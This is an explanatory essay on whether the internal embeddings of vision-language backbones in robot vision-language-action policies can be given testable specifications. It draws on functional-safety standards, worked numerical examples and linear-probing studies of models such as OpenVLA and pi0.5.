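# Can the embeddings of a vision-language backbone in a robot policy be given a verifiable specification?

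## Robot policies, vision-language backbones and component specifications

A robot policy is a learned controller that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the eggplant into the pot", into motion commands. Many recent policies contain a vision-language model (VLM), a network first trained on images and text, mostly from the web, for tasks such as captioning pictures and answering questions about them. A policy built on a VLM is called a vision-language-action model (VLA), and the VLM is its backbone.

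Pretrained backbones are attractive because they bring knowledge of objects and words that no robot dataset could supply. Robot learning has historically relied on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). The survey traces the term vision-language-action model (VLA) to RT-2 and reviews 89 works up to October 2026. By the end of 2025, nearly all the leading VLAs started from a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), according to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

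The vision-language backbone in a robot policy is a ready-made part, often from another supplier. Engineers who build safety-related machines normally accept such a part based on a written specification of what it delivers and under which conditions. The backbone delivers embeddings, large arrays of numbers that the rest of the policy converts into motion, but it comes with no such specification.

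### From camera image to motion

Kadam and Parsa write a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ at time $t$ consists of the camera images, the instruction and, in many systems, the robot's state (its joint angles and gripper opening). The output $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ motion commands. VLAs differ mainly in how they get from $o_t$ to $A_t$.

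OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, is the simplest example because the backbone itself outputs the motion command. Each control step starts with one 224 by 224 pixel image and the instruction. Two vision encoders (networks that turn pictures into arrays of numbers) process the image separately. SigLIP, trained on pictures paired with captions, is good at identifying objects, while DINOv2, trained on pictures alone, keeps more of the geometry. Each encoder produces 256 arrays, one for each small patch of the image (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). OpenVLA joins the two arrays for each patch end to end, and a small projector network converts the result into the language model's input format. A tokenizer cuts the instruction into word fragments, and each fragment also becomes an array. A patch or fragment in this form is called a token.

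The tokens then pass through the language model, a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token, according to *ROCKET* (2026). Each layer recomputes the array of every token from that token's previous array and those of the tokens before it. In the notation of Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*,

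$$X_{\ell+1} = \mathsf{T}_{\ell+1}(X_\ell), \qquad X_\ell \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times d},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the number of values per token and $\mathsf{T}_{\ell+1}$ the layer. Every $X_\ell$ is a set of embeddings. The 256 image tokens alone give 256 × 4,096, or about a million, numbers after each layer, and about 33 million over all 32 layers. The policy produces them afresh at every control step.

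The model predicts the next token from its last layer, as a chatbot does, but here each token stands for part of a movement. An OpenVLA action has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for opening or closing it. The developers divided the range of each number, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of its values in the training data, into 256 equal bins. They then overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with these bins. If the range for forward and backward movement were, hypothetically, 20 mm in each direction per step, each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide. The model emits seven tokens one after another, the software looks up the seven values and the arm moves. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that the model does this about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card. Each time, it starts from a new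 image with no memory of the previous one.

The other main design uses a separate network for motion, called the action head or, in many papers, the action expert. *$\pi_0$* (2024) added an action head with 300 million parameters to a VLM, for a total of 3.3 billion. In its successor, $\pi_{0.5}$, from the company Physical Intelligence, the backbone and the action head each have 18 layers, with 2,048 numbers per token in the backbone and 1,024 in the action head (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). At every layer, the action head computes how much weight each action it is working on should give to each backbone token, and mixes in information from the backbone's embeddings in those proportions. The embeddings of the image and the instruction do not depend on anything in the action head.

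The action head turns noise into motion by a method called flow matching. Mohsen, Elkaffash and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA*, set it out compactly. During training, the developers blend a demonstrated action chunk $\mathbf{A}$ with random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$,

$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\mathbf{A} + \tau\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

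and train the head to predict the difference $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} - \mathbf{A}$ from the blend, the value of $\tau$ and the backbone's embeddings. In operation there is no demonstrated chunk. The head starts from pure noise at $\tau = 1$ and subtracts a tenth of its predicted difference ten times over. Take a single number whose right value is 0.4 and a noise value of −1.0. A perfect head would predict a difference of −1.4 every time, so each step would add 0.14, and after ten steps the number would stand at 0.4. The only thing that tells the head to aim for 0.4 rather than some other value is the set of embeddings, together with whatever the head learned in training about how robots usually move.

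π0.5 needs ten of these steps to produce a chunk of 50 actions, each with 18 or 19 numbers for two arms, grippers, a torso and a wheeled base. It sends targets to the motors at 50 Hz, so a full chunk covers one second. Simple controllers follow the targets, and no motion planner or collision check stands between the action head and the motors. Before the chunk, the backbone also writes out a short subtask in words, for instance "pick up the plate", and the action head works from that text instead of the original instruction.

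SmolVLA and GR00T N1 also have a separate action head, but it uses less of the backbone. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova et al., 2025) discards the second half of the backbone's layers and gives the action head the features of the first half, which roughly halves the computation in both networks. *GR00T N1* (NVIDIA, 2025) uses only the twelfth layer's embeddings. NVIDIA found that the policy ran faster and had a higher success rate with a middle layer than with the final one. "The output of the backbone" could therefore mean the last layer's embeddings in OpenVLA, the twelfth layer's in GR00T N1 and those of all 18 layers in π0.5.

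Papers differ on whether the backbone and the action head are two components. Buurmeijer and colleagues treat π0.5 as a hybrid of a transformer and a separate action expert. Kadam and Parsa count its predecessor, π0, as a single network because the expert sits inside the same transformer and draws on the VLM's tokens at every layer. They reserve the label "dual system" for policies like GR00T N1, in which one network passes a single latent to another. Both descriptions of the π models are accurate, but a requirement at the boundary depends a good deal on whether the boundary is one array, as in GR00T N1, or eighteen, as in π0. Kadam and Parsa also describe hierarchical policies, in which a high-level model gives a separately trained controller something an engineer can read and inspect directly, such as a line of text or a path drawn on the image.

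When a policy predicts actions in chunks, each set of embeddings matters more, because the robot may act on it for some time before the policy receives a new observation. Shukor and colleagues note that the robot typically carries out the whole chunk first. Mohsen and colleagues measured the effect on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 manipulation tasks, using a SmolVLA that predicts 50 actions of seven numbers each. The simulated robot succeeded in 75.9% of attempts when the policy received a new observation after every action, 71.0% after every 25 actions, and 53.9% only after all 50. The policy's weights were the same in all three conditions, so the drop comes from acting on outdated observations.

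### Frozen and further-trained backbones

Policy developers can freeze the backbone, leaving it as its supplier released it, or continue training it on robot data. Mohsen and colleagues froze the whole backbone and trained only the action head. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA froze the language part of the backbone and trained the rest, including the part that processes images.

OpenVLA trained its whole model on 970,000 robot episodes and made 27 passes through the data, whereas language model training usually makes one or two. Earlier work on VLMs had suggested freezing the vision encoder to preserve what it had learned from the web. OpenVLA found the opposite for robots and called further training of the encoder crucial. It hypothesized, but did not separately test, that the pretrained encoder captured too little fine spatial detail for precise control. If so, the embeddings of an unmodified VLM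 may lack some of the spatial detail a robot needs.

Further training can damage what the backbone has already learned, because a newly added action head starts with random weights and sends training signals (gradients) back into the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes to block those signals between the action head and the backbone, so that the head learns from the backbone's embeddings without altering them. Blocking makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly, as tokens, from the robot data. The backbone therefore still changes as it learns this prediction task.

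An action head can also depend on this training more than its builders expect. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, replaces the action tokens with a small network that outputs continuous values. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) tested it with the backbone frozen and found that it did not work at all, because OpenVLA-OFT feeds the backbone placeholder tokens that start as zeros and stay untrained when the backbone is frozen. Other policies run well on frozen backbones, but in this one the original VLM could not replace the version that had been trained further.

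Earlier findings about a released backbone still apply if the robot policy keeps it frozen, but they may not if further training changes its weights. Engineers also cannot rely on knowing what SigLIP, DINOv2 or Llama 2 was originally trained on, because *OpenVLA* notes that their weights are public but details of their training data are not.

### What a component specification does

A component specification states what a component must deliver and under which conditions, precisely enough that someone can check its outputs. Suppose a conventional robot cell uses a camera and an object detector to find a metal part on a bench so that an arm can pick it up. The detector's specification might read: "When one part lies fully in view and the light on the bench is between 300 and 1,000 lux, the detector shall report the part's position to within 10 mm."

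The 10 mm limit on the detector's error comes from the gripper's clearance. If the open gripper leaves 15 mm on each side of the part and the arm can be off by up to 5 mm, the detector can be off by up to 10 mm. The requirement is derived by working back from a possible failure of the machine, here a finger striking the part, to a number that one component has to meet.

Testing it is straightforward. An engineer places the part at positions measured with a calibrated instrument, varies the light across the stated range, and compares each reported position $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ with the measured one $(x, y)$. An image passes if

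$$\sqrt{(\hat{x}-x)^2 + (\hat{y}-y)^2} \le 10\ \text{mm}$$

and fails otherwise. No finite test proves the requirement for every possible image, but it supports a definite claim. If 300 independent images, drawn from the stated conditions, all pass, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in a hundred would fail under those conditions (if the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%). At 2,000 lux the test supports no claim at all, and the specification makes that visible too.

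The specification is most useful later, when people reuse the part. The gripper's designer can rely on the 10 mm error limit without knowing how the detector works. Another team can use the same detector in a different cell after checking that the new cell's lighting is in the stated range and that its gripper tolerates a 10 mm error. The owner can replace the detector with a better one by running the same test. When a pick fails, engineers can use the log to work out who has to fix it, since a reported position 14 mm off points to the detector and one 4 mm off points elsewhere.

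The detector may well be a neural network whose own embeddings nobody can interpret. Its specification still works because its output is a position in millimetres, which an engineer can compare with a measured position.

### Reused software in safety standards

Functional-safety standards make this practice compulsory for software that can cause harm when it malfunctions. In ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, clause 12 of part 8 is titled "Qualification of software components" (ISO, 2011). BSI, the British standards body, lists the same clause number and title for a 2016 draft of the revised part. The clause covers existing software that a manufacturer wants to reuse. To qualify such a component, the manufacturer needs a specification of it and evidence that it complies with its requirements and suits the intended use. IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard from which ISO 26262 descends,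 requires a safety manual for a pre-existing software element. The manual must describe the element precisely enough for an assessor to judge a safety function that depends on it.

ISO 26262 also covers software developed for reuse before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into, as a "safety element out of context". According to the chip maker Renesas, the supplier assumes a scope and a set of safety requirements, then develops the component against them. The supplier's documents include a specification of the software safety requirements and a safety manual that states the assumptions, which the customer has to check against the real vehicle. A company that releases a VLM without knowing which robots will use it is in a similar position, except that it has assumed no requirements for the embeddings.

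The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, lists the review report on software component qualification among the reports relevant to a safety assessment and says that verbal statements are not enough.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and, according to the scope published by BSI, does not address the nominal performance of the system. This limits its use for learned components, because a detector that runs exactly as built but is 14 mm off in dim light has arguably not malfunctioned. ISO 26262 is also a road-vehicle standard, so it does not cover robot arms in a factory or a kitchen. Its order of work still carries over to them, in that someone writes down what the component must deliver and someone else can then check it.

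### Embeddings as the output of a component

The corresponding output in a VLA is an embedding, an array of numbers that the backbone passes to its own next layer or to the action head. To find out what an embedding contains, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the embedding. Buurmeijer and colleagues use a linear probe, the simplest kind. They average the embeddings of all tokens at a layer into a vector $x$ and fit weights $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $W^\top x + b$ is as close as possible to the known value, such as the height of the gripper. To find out whether an embedding affects the robot's motion, researchers use an intervention, which means they deliberately change the embedding while the policy is running and check whether the action changes. Buurmeijer and colleagues add the same small vector to every token's embedding.

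An interface contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold. The detector's specification already has this form. It assumes one part in full view and light between 300 and 1,000 lux, and it guarantees a position within 10 mm.

When a VLA replaces the detector in the cell, the gripper still has 15 mm of clearance, but the backbone passes embeddings to the action head instead of a position in millimetres. Those embeddings may contain the part's position, and a probe might even recover it to within 10 mm, but the action head may use other information in them. The question is whether the embeddings can still have a verifiable specification, meaning a requirement that an engineer can derive from the robot's needs, test with a clear pass or fail, and rely on when the same backbone is used in another policy or for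 a new task.

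## Why the embeddings have no requirement to be checked against

The part detector in the example cell had a 10 mm limit because an engineer could say what its output should have been and how wrong it could be before a finger struck the part. Nobody can readily say either for the embeddings of a VLM backbone, for three reasons. First, perception tasks are hard to specify completely, whatever form the output takes. Second, safety guidance places requirements on outputs that can contribute to a hazard, and an embedding does not normally count as one. Third, training does not determine what each number in an embedding means.

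### Perception tasks resist complete specification

Under ISO 26262, engineers start from a hazard, such as following another car too closely. They write a safety goal, refine it step by step into software requirements, and check each step against the one before. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed whether each of the standard's software requirements suits machine learning. They point out that the procedure assumes complete requirements for every component, and ask what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be. Rules capture only part of a human category like "pedestrian", and examples have to supply the rest. Engineers building a kitchen robot face the same problem in specifying "eggplant" and "in the pot".

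Developers use machine learning for these tasks partly because nobody can write down the rules. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), by a working group of aerospace, railway and automotive engineers, lists "specifiability" among seven main obstacles to certification. The group also notes that data essentially determine how a learned component behaves, whereas instructions determine how conventional software behaves.

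Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea that the training data are the specification. A specification covers every input that meets its conditions, including unseen ones, as the 10 mm limit did for any image taken between 300 and 1,000 lux. A training set covers only its own examples. It may be unrepresentative, it often contains few dangerous cases, and over the years the conditions of use can become different from those in the data. A good result on the training set does not verify the network either, because training adjusts the network to fit those examples.

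Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply when a component lacks a specification or cannot be read by people. They gave the highly recommended methods double weight. For a human-readable component without a specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remained. For a specified component that people cannot read, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remained. They gave no score for a component that, like a VLM backbone, is neither human-readable nor specified.

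They remark that a reviewer who walks through a pedestrian classifier can spot bad logic even without a specification, because every human is an expert on recognizing pedestrians. Nobody is an expert on what the 1,500th number of an embedding should be, so embeddings are harder to check than most learned components.

A partial specification is still possible for many perception tasks. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accepts that nobody can list the correct output for every input outside trivial applications, and proposes to constrain the outputs instead. For every input $i$ that meets a set of assumptions $A$, the output $M(i)$ has to meet a set of guarantees $G$:

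$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)).$$

The guarantees may allow for bounded errors. To derive them from Burton's example, "detect a pedestrian in the road," engineers have to decide which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many times in a row it can miss one before the vehicle does something unsafe. The resulting specification is incomplete, but a tester can apply it because the output and the right answer are both about pedestrians.

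The difficulty of specifying perception cannot by itself explain why embeddings have no requirement, because engineers write requirements for object detectors despite the same difficulty.

### Safety guidance attaches requirements to outputs that can cause harm

Engineers who follow AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring learned components in autonomous systems, derive such requirements from a safety assessment of the whole system (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). The assessment has to establish how a wrong output from the component could contribute to a hazard. For a car approaching a crossing, engineers might require the object detector to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away.

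They then translate this into requirements they can measure on the network's output. In the guidance's example, no bounding box (the rectangle that the detector draws around a person) may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. Other sample requirements limit the position error to 5 pixels, set a minimum accuracy of 0.93 for detecting that a person is present, and require the same performance across a defined range of lighting.

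The requirements must concern the outputs that the assessment identified as safety-related, so generic performance measures are not enough. In the guidance's example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 matters more than misreading it as 30, but a plain accuracy score counts each as one error. Machine-learning developers often regard the requirements as implicit in the data and like the freedom this gives them. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this but still insist on explicit requirements, because safety incidents are rare and data that leave the requirement vague give little assurance about them.

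In the robot cell, the motion command is the output that can drive a finger into the part, so an engineer who follows AMLAS would write the requirement for the complete policy, not for the backbone alone. The engineer could not divide the 10 mm between the two networks, for example as 6 mm for the backbone and 4 mm for the action head, because the backbone does not output a position that could be 6 mm off.

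AMLAS allows requirements on other properties, such as interpretability, if engineers link them clearly to a safety outcome. Engineers could add a requirement on embeddings the same way, but they would first have to show that violating it leads to dangerous motion.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, takes a similar approach. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), the starting points that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends include the functional requirements, the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system, a definition of the system's input space, and shortcomings found in operation.

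The paper, from the chip maker Qualcomm, applies this to a module that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is permitted. The module must be right at least 99% of the time in ordinary day and night driving, and lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 metres. It must also report a confidence score at least five times a second, and a score below 0.80 must trigger a driver alert and braking within 100 milliseconds. Other requirements cover camera calibration and the age of the map. They all concern quantities with an agreed meaning, rather than the network's intermediate computations.

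Even for such modules, ISO/PAS 8800 may assume too much. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues object that the standard presupposes someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into verifiable performance figures and assigned them to the AI component. ISO 21448, the companion standard on performance limitations, suggests such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it. Werling and colleagues offer their own framework as the remedy, so they have an interest in finding fault with the standards. Still, the gap is real for anyone who needs to derive a numerical performance requirement for a neural network from a hazard.

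Their own example shows what a successful breakdown is worth. A camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times, from which the authors estimate failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to react if two or more sensors miss, so

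$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Testing the car as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Testing the sensors separately takes a hundredth as many, but only if the sensors fail independently and engineers know what counts as a miss for each one. There is no defined miss for the embeddings a backbone passes to an action head, so engineers have to test the policy as a whole, which takes many more trials.

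### Training does not fix what each number means

Suppose that an engineer decided to write a requirement for the embedding anyway, directly on its numbers. Take a toy backbone that passes on only two numbers, $z = (2, 1)$, to a head that multiplies them by the weights 3 and −1 and adds the results:

$$a = 3 \times 2 + (-1) \times 1 = 5.$$

Let the action $a$ be a movement of 5 mm towards the part. The engineer notices that the first number exceeds 1.5 whenever the part is within reach, and writes the requirement "The first number shall exceed 1.5 whenever the part is within reach."

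Now swap the two numbers in the backbone's output and swap the head's weights to match. The embedding becomes $(1, 2)$, the weights become $(-1, 3)$, and

$$a = (-1) \times 1 + 3 \times 2 = 5.$$

The robot makes the same movement for this image and for every other image. The requirement now fails, because the first number is 1.

Training does not favor either version, because developers train the policy by comparing its predicted motion with demonstrated motion, and both versions predict the same motion on every example. Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rho* that the Rho policy family from Microsoft Research also trains its backbone on questions about images in about one of every ten updates. Those updates score the text that the backbone produces, so they do not determine the embeddings either. Which version a developer ends up with depends on the starting weights and the order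 of the training data.

Swapping is only the simplest case. If $W$ holds the head's weights and $M$ is any matrix that can be inverted, then

$$a = Wz = (WM^{-1})(Mz),$$

so a backbone that outputs $Mz$ and a head with weights $WM^{-1}$ make the same policy. In the toy example, $M$ could replace the first number by the sum of both. The embedding becomes $(3, 1)$, the weights become $(3, -4)$, and the action is $9 - 4 = 5$ again. A quantity that used to sit in one number is now mixed with another.

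The backbone can deliver its numbers in a different order or mixture without changing the robot's motion if the head is trained with it and starts with a learned linear map, which can adapt to the change. Rho's head starts with such a map, a matrix of 3,072 by 2,048 weights, or about 6.3 million. In a real transformer, a reordering has to run through all the layers consistently, and the normalization steps between layers rule out many of the more general mixtures. They still allow reorderings, and the number of possible orders for 3,072 numbers has more than 9,000 digits. If a hand-written controller read the first number as a height in millimetres, reordering the numbers would change the robot's motion, so training would have to respect that meaning.

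The argument matters less for one fixed version of the weights, because the order of the numbers doesn't change. The engineer's observation about the first number may be true of that network, but it gives no information about a backbone from another supplier, or about the next one the same supplier trains from scratch. A requirement that doesn't refer to a particular coordinate, such as "Some weighted sum of the numbers gives the part's position to within 10 mm", still applies after the backbone is replaced, provided that the engineer may refit the sum's weights.

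Further training of an existing backbone lies in between. It starts from weights that already have an order, so a wholesale swap is unlikely, but a gradual shift is plausible. While pretraining Rho on robot data, Bagaria and colleagues set the backbone's peak learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights, at a hundredth of the action head's. When adapting the policy to a particular task, they used the higher rate for both, so the backbone could change faster at that stage.

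### Developers choose the place of the interface by tuning

A requirement also needs a fixed output to apply to. The detector in the cell has one output, which its designer defined before training. VLA developers choose which embeddings the head receives by trying several options and keeping the one with the highest success rate.

Rho's backbone has 32 layers, and all 12 blocks of the head read the same embeddings, taken after layer 14. Bagaria and colleagues compared this with a version in which successive blocks read different layers. They tested both on RoboEval, a set of eight simulated tasks, with 100 attempts per task in each of three passes. The success rate was 67.3% with the shared layer and 60.5% with different layers. This is good evidence for using one layer rather than several, but it does not show whether layer 14 is better than its neighbours.

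Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ABot-M0*, chose a different layer. Their backbone, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, had already been trained on robot data. They connected an action head to its last layer, to a layer about 70% of the way through, or to the last 16 layers together, and measured success on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with seven kinds of deliberate disturbance.

| Disturbance | Last layer (%) | Intermediate layer (%) | Last 16 layers (%) |
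|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 39.9 | 38.2 | 36.9 |
| Robot | 63.7 | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| Language | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Light | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.9 |
| Background | 93.1 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Noise | 60.6 | 64.3 | 51.1 |
| Layout | 76.8 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| Total | 71.0 | 69.0 | 67.4 |

The developers kept the last layer. It beat the intermediate layer by two points overall, largely because it did almost 14 points better under disturbances to the robot. The intermediate layer did better with changed wording, changed light or image noise, so a developer who expected noisy cameras and a robot in a standard position could reasonably have chosen it. In another version, 64 additional learned tokens collected information from the last layer and passed it on in place of the ordinary embeddings. That version scored 70.0%, within a point of the version the developers kept.

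In NVIDIA's tests on GR00T N1, a middle layer had worked better than the final one. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on robot data makes the deepest layers more relevant to action. That could explain some of the disagreement, though the policies also differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, further tuning can change which layer a requirement should refer to.

### What a description of a frozen backbone would have to achieve

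A supporter of specifying embeddings could reasonably reply that an engineer can freeze one version of the weights, fix the layer, and describe the embeddings it produces. Nobody needs to have planned what the numbers mean, just as a buyer can measure the strength of a steel bar without knowing how the mill made it. This approach suits some stages of development. Rho, for example, can learn from a person's corrections after deployment while its backbone and action-generating network stay frozen, because only a small additional module changes.

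The reply solves the swap problem for that one version. But to serve as a requirement, the description has to state a property, come with a test, be linked to safe action, and hold beyond the data the test is based on.

The property has to be definite enough for two people to agree on whether an embedding has it. In Burton's formula, this property is the content of $G$. For example, "At layer 14 of this version, a given weighted sum of the embedding's numbers equals the part's horizontal position to within 10 mm, in light between 300 and 1,000 lux" is definite enough, but "The embeddings represent the scene well" is not.

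Testing an embedding requires a measured correct position, as testing the detector did. The tester also has to convert the embedding into a position before comparing the two. If the result is 14 mm off, either the embedding lacks the information or the conversion is poor, and the tester has to determine which.

Under AMLAS, every safety requirement must be linked to safe action, and a property can be true and testable without that link. Suppose the toy embedding has a third number, so that $z = (2, 1, 7)$, and the head's weights are $(3, -1, 0)$. The action is still 5 whatever the third number is. If that number gives the exact height of the part in centimetres, a test of its accuracy would pass every time but reveal nothing about where the gripper is going.

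Validity beyond the test data is what separates a specification from a training set. A description made from 10,000 recorded images is itself a finite set of examples, and the objections of Salay and Czarnecki apply to it as well. Burton's treatment of failure rates shows how large the error can be. He would accept a system if the probability of meeting the guarantee, over the inputs it meets in operation, is high enough. Nobody knows that distribution of inputs exactly for a complex environment, so engineers use the failure rate on a sample instead:

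$$\lambda = \frac{\text{number of sampled inputs that meet } A \text{ but violate } G}{\text{number of sampled inputs that meet } A}.$$

Suppose a property of the embedding fails on 0.1% of images in bright light and 10% in dim light, and the robot spends 5% of its working time in dim light. The true failure rate is then $0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 10\%$, or about 0.6%. A test set from a bright laboratory would give an estimate of 0.1%, and one with equal shares of bright and dim images would give about 5%. Burton therefore wants test inputs that both represent the conditions of use and can expose failures. An engineer testing the detector could vary the light because that was an obvious choice. Choosing the right variations for an embedding requires some knowledge of what makes the property fail, and a description of one frozen network on one set of images does not supply that knowledge.

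## The case for probing the embeddings

Supporters of probing start from requirements on weighted sums of the embedding's numbers, since requirements of this kind can still be applied if the numbers are reordered. In their view, a VLM backbone does deliver quantities with an agreed meaning, such as the gripper's height in millimetres. Each quantity is spread over thousands of numbers, and a linear probe extracts it. A supplier could then state which quantities an embedding carries and how accurately, much as a sensor maker does.

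### How a linear probe is trained and scored

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether layer 20 of a backbone encodes the gripper's height. The engineer needs recorded robot episodes with a measured height for every image. Following the procedure of Buurmeijer and colleagues, the engineer runs each image $i$ and its instruction through the policy with frozen weights and saves the average of all the token embeddings at that layer as a vector $x^{(i)}$.

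With $K$ images and measured heights $\xi^{(1)}, \dots, \xi^{(K)}$, the engineer then looks for the weights $W$ and offset $b$ that make the squared errors as small as possible:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(W^\top x^{(i)} + b - \xi^{(i)}\right)^2.$$

For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the gripper is open, a penalty for confident wrong answers replaces the squared error. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) fits the same kind of map to π0.5 for monitoring the robot while it works.

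The probe is deliberately simple. A weighted sum does very little computation, so if it recovers the height, the backbone has done most of the computing. A large network could compute the height from the raw picture, so its success would reveal little about the backbone. But even a simple probe on π0.5's backbone has 2,049 adjustable values for each quantity (2,048 weights and an offset), enough to match 2,000 measured heights exactly, almost regardless of what the embeddings contain. The engineer therefore scores the probe on recordings not used to fit it. Buurmeijer and colleagues held back 10% of theirs. Some researchers also fit the probe to meaningless labels as a control.

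The usual score is $R^2$, which compares the probe's errors with the errors of someone who guesses the average height $\bar\xi$ every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\xi^{(i)} - \hat\xi^{(i)})^2}{\sum_i (\xi^{(i)} - \bar\xi)^2},$$

where $\hat\xi^{(i)}$ is the probe's prediction. A score of 1 means no error, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. To turn the score into millimetres, an engineer has to know how much the heights vary in the test data. If their standard deviation is $s$, the typical (root-mean-square) error is $s\sqrt{1-R^2}$. For heights with a standard deviation of 100 mm, an $R^2$ of 0.92 means a typical error of 28 mm, and an error of 10 mm takes an $R^2$ of 0.99. If the gripper hardly moved in the test data and $s$ were 20 mm, a probe with the same 10 mm error would score only 0.75. A published $R^2$ is therefore not yet a tolerance.

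### What probes recover

Supporters can point to an early result on OpenVLA in which the probes gave plain statements about the scene. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, took 33 sets of embeddings, one from the language model's input and one from each of its 32 layers. They fitted two probes to each set, 66 in all. One probe predicted 224 statements about objects, such as whether a bowl is on the plate or a drawer is open. The other predicted 12 statements about the action, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl or should now move towards the plate. Each probe has the form

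$$\hat{\mathbf y} = \sigma(\mathbf W \mathbf h + \mathbf b),$$

where $\mathbf h$ is the embedding and $\sigma$ squeezes each result into the range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The simulator supplied the true answers.

Probe accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers and clearly lower at the input. Lu and colleagues did not find the order they had expected, with early layers better for objects and later layers better for actions. They also connected the probes to DIARC, a rule-based control system, so that its rules could catch contradictions, such as a bowl reported to be both on the plate and in a drawer. Nobody could write such a rule directly in terms of the embedding's numbers.

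Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their test was easy. They recorded five successful episodes for each of ten tasks, and in every task the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. Only the two black bowls change places between tasks, so most relations between objects stay the same. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in under 1% or over 99% of the training images, but they did not balance the rest. If a statement is true in 5% of the images, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.90 may mean little. They did test on whole episodes held out from training, which matters because neighbouring images in an episode look almost the same. Since they kept only successful episodes, the result is weak evidence about the moments before a failure, which interest a safety engineer most.

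Buurmeijer and colleagues asked for measured quantities instead of true-or-false statements, and gave the idea a formal definition. A feature $\xi$ is *observable* at layer $\ell$ if a single map $f_\ell$ satisfies

$$f_\ell(x_\ell) = \xi(\tau)$$

for every input, where $x_\ell$ is the averaged embedding and $\tau$ is the robot's trajectory. The important words are "a single map", since a separate map for each scene would prove nothing about the layer. No real probe is exact, so they treat the accuracy of a fitted probe as a matter of degree.

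The experiments covered OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a relative of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens). The data came from the LIBERO simulation and from two collections of real robot recordings, DROID and BridgeData V2. At the best layer, probes recovered the gripper's position and orientation, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 1.00 for position and 0.53 to 0.99 for orientation. They identified almost perfectly whether the gripper was open.

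The robot's next motion was harder to recover in every case. Scores for actions fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, while scores for positions hardly changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues offer two explanations. Real demonstrations are noisier, and a policy trained on varied human demonstrations may represent several possible motions, while one trained on scripted demonstrations represents only one. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) compared several ways of training a policy, and the best reached an $R^2$ of 0.60 for the action, at layer 22.

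Results on actions also seem to depend on the setup. In an earlier abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues called action-related features in OpenVLA "poorly linearly separable" and contrasted them with those in π0.5. In the fuller version, they report usable action information in both designs, and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between designs.

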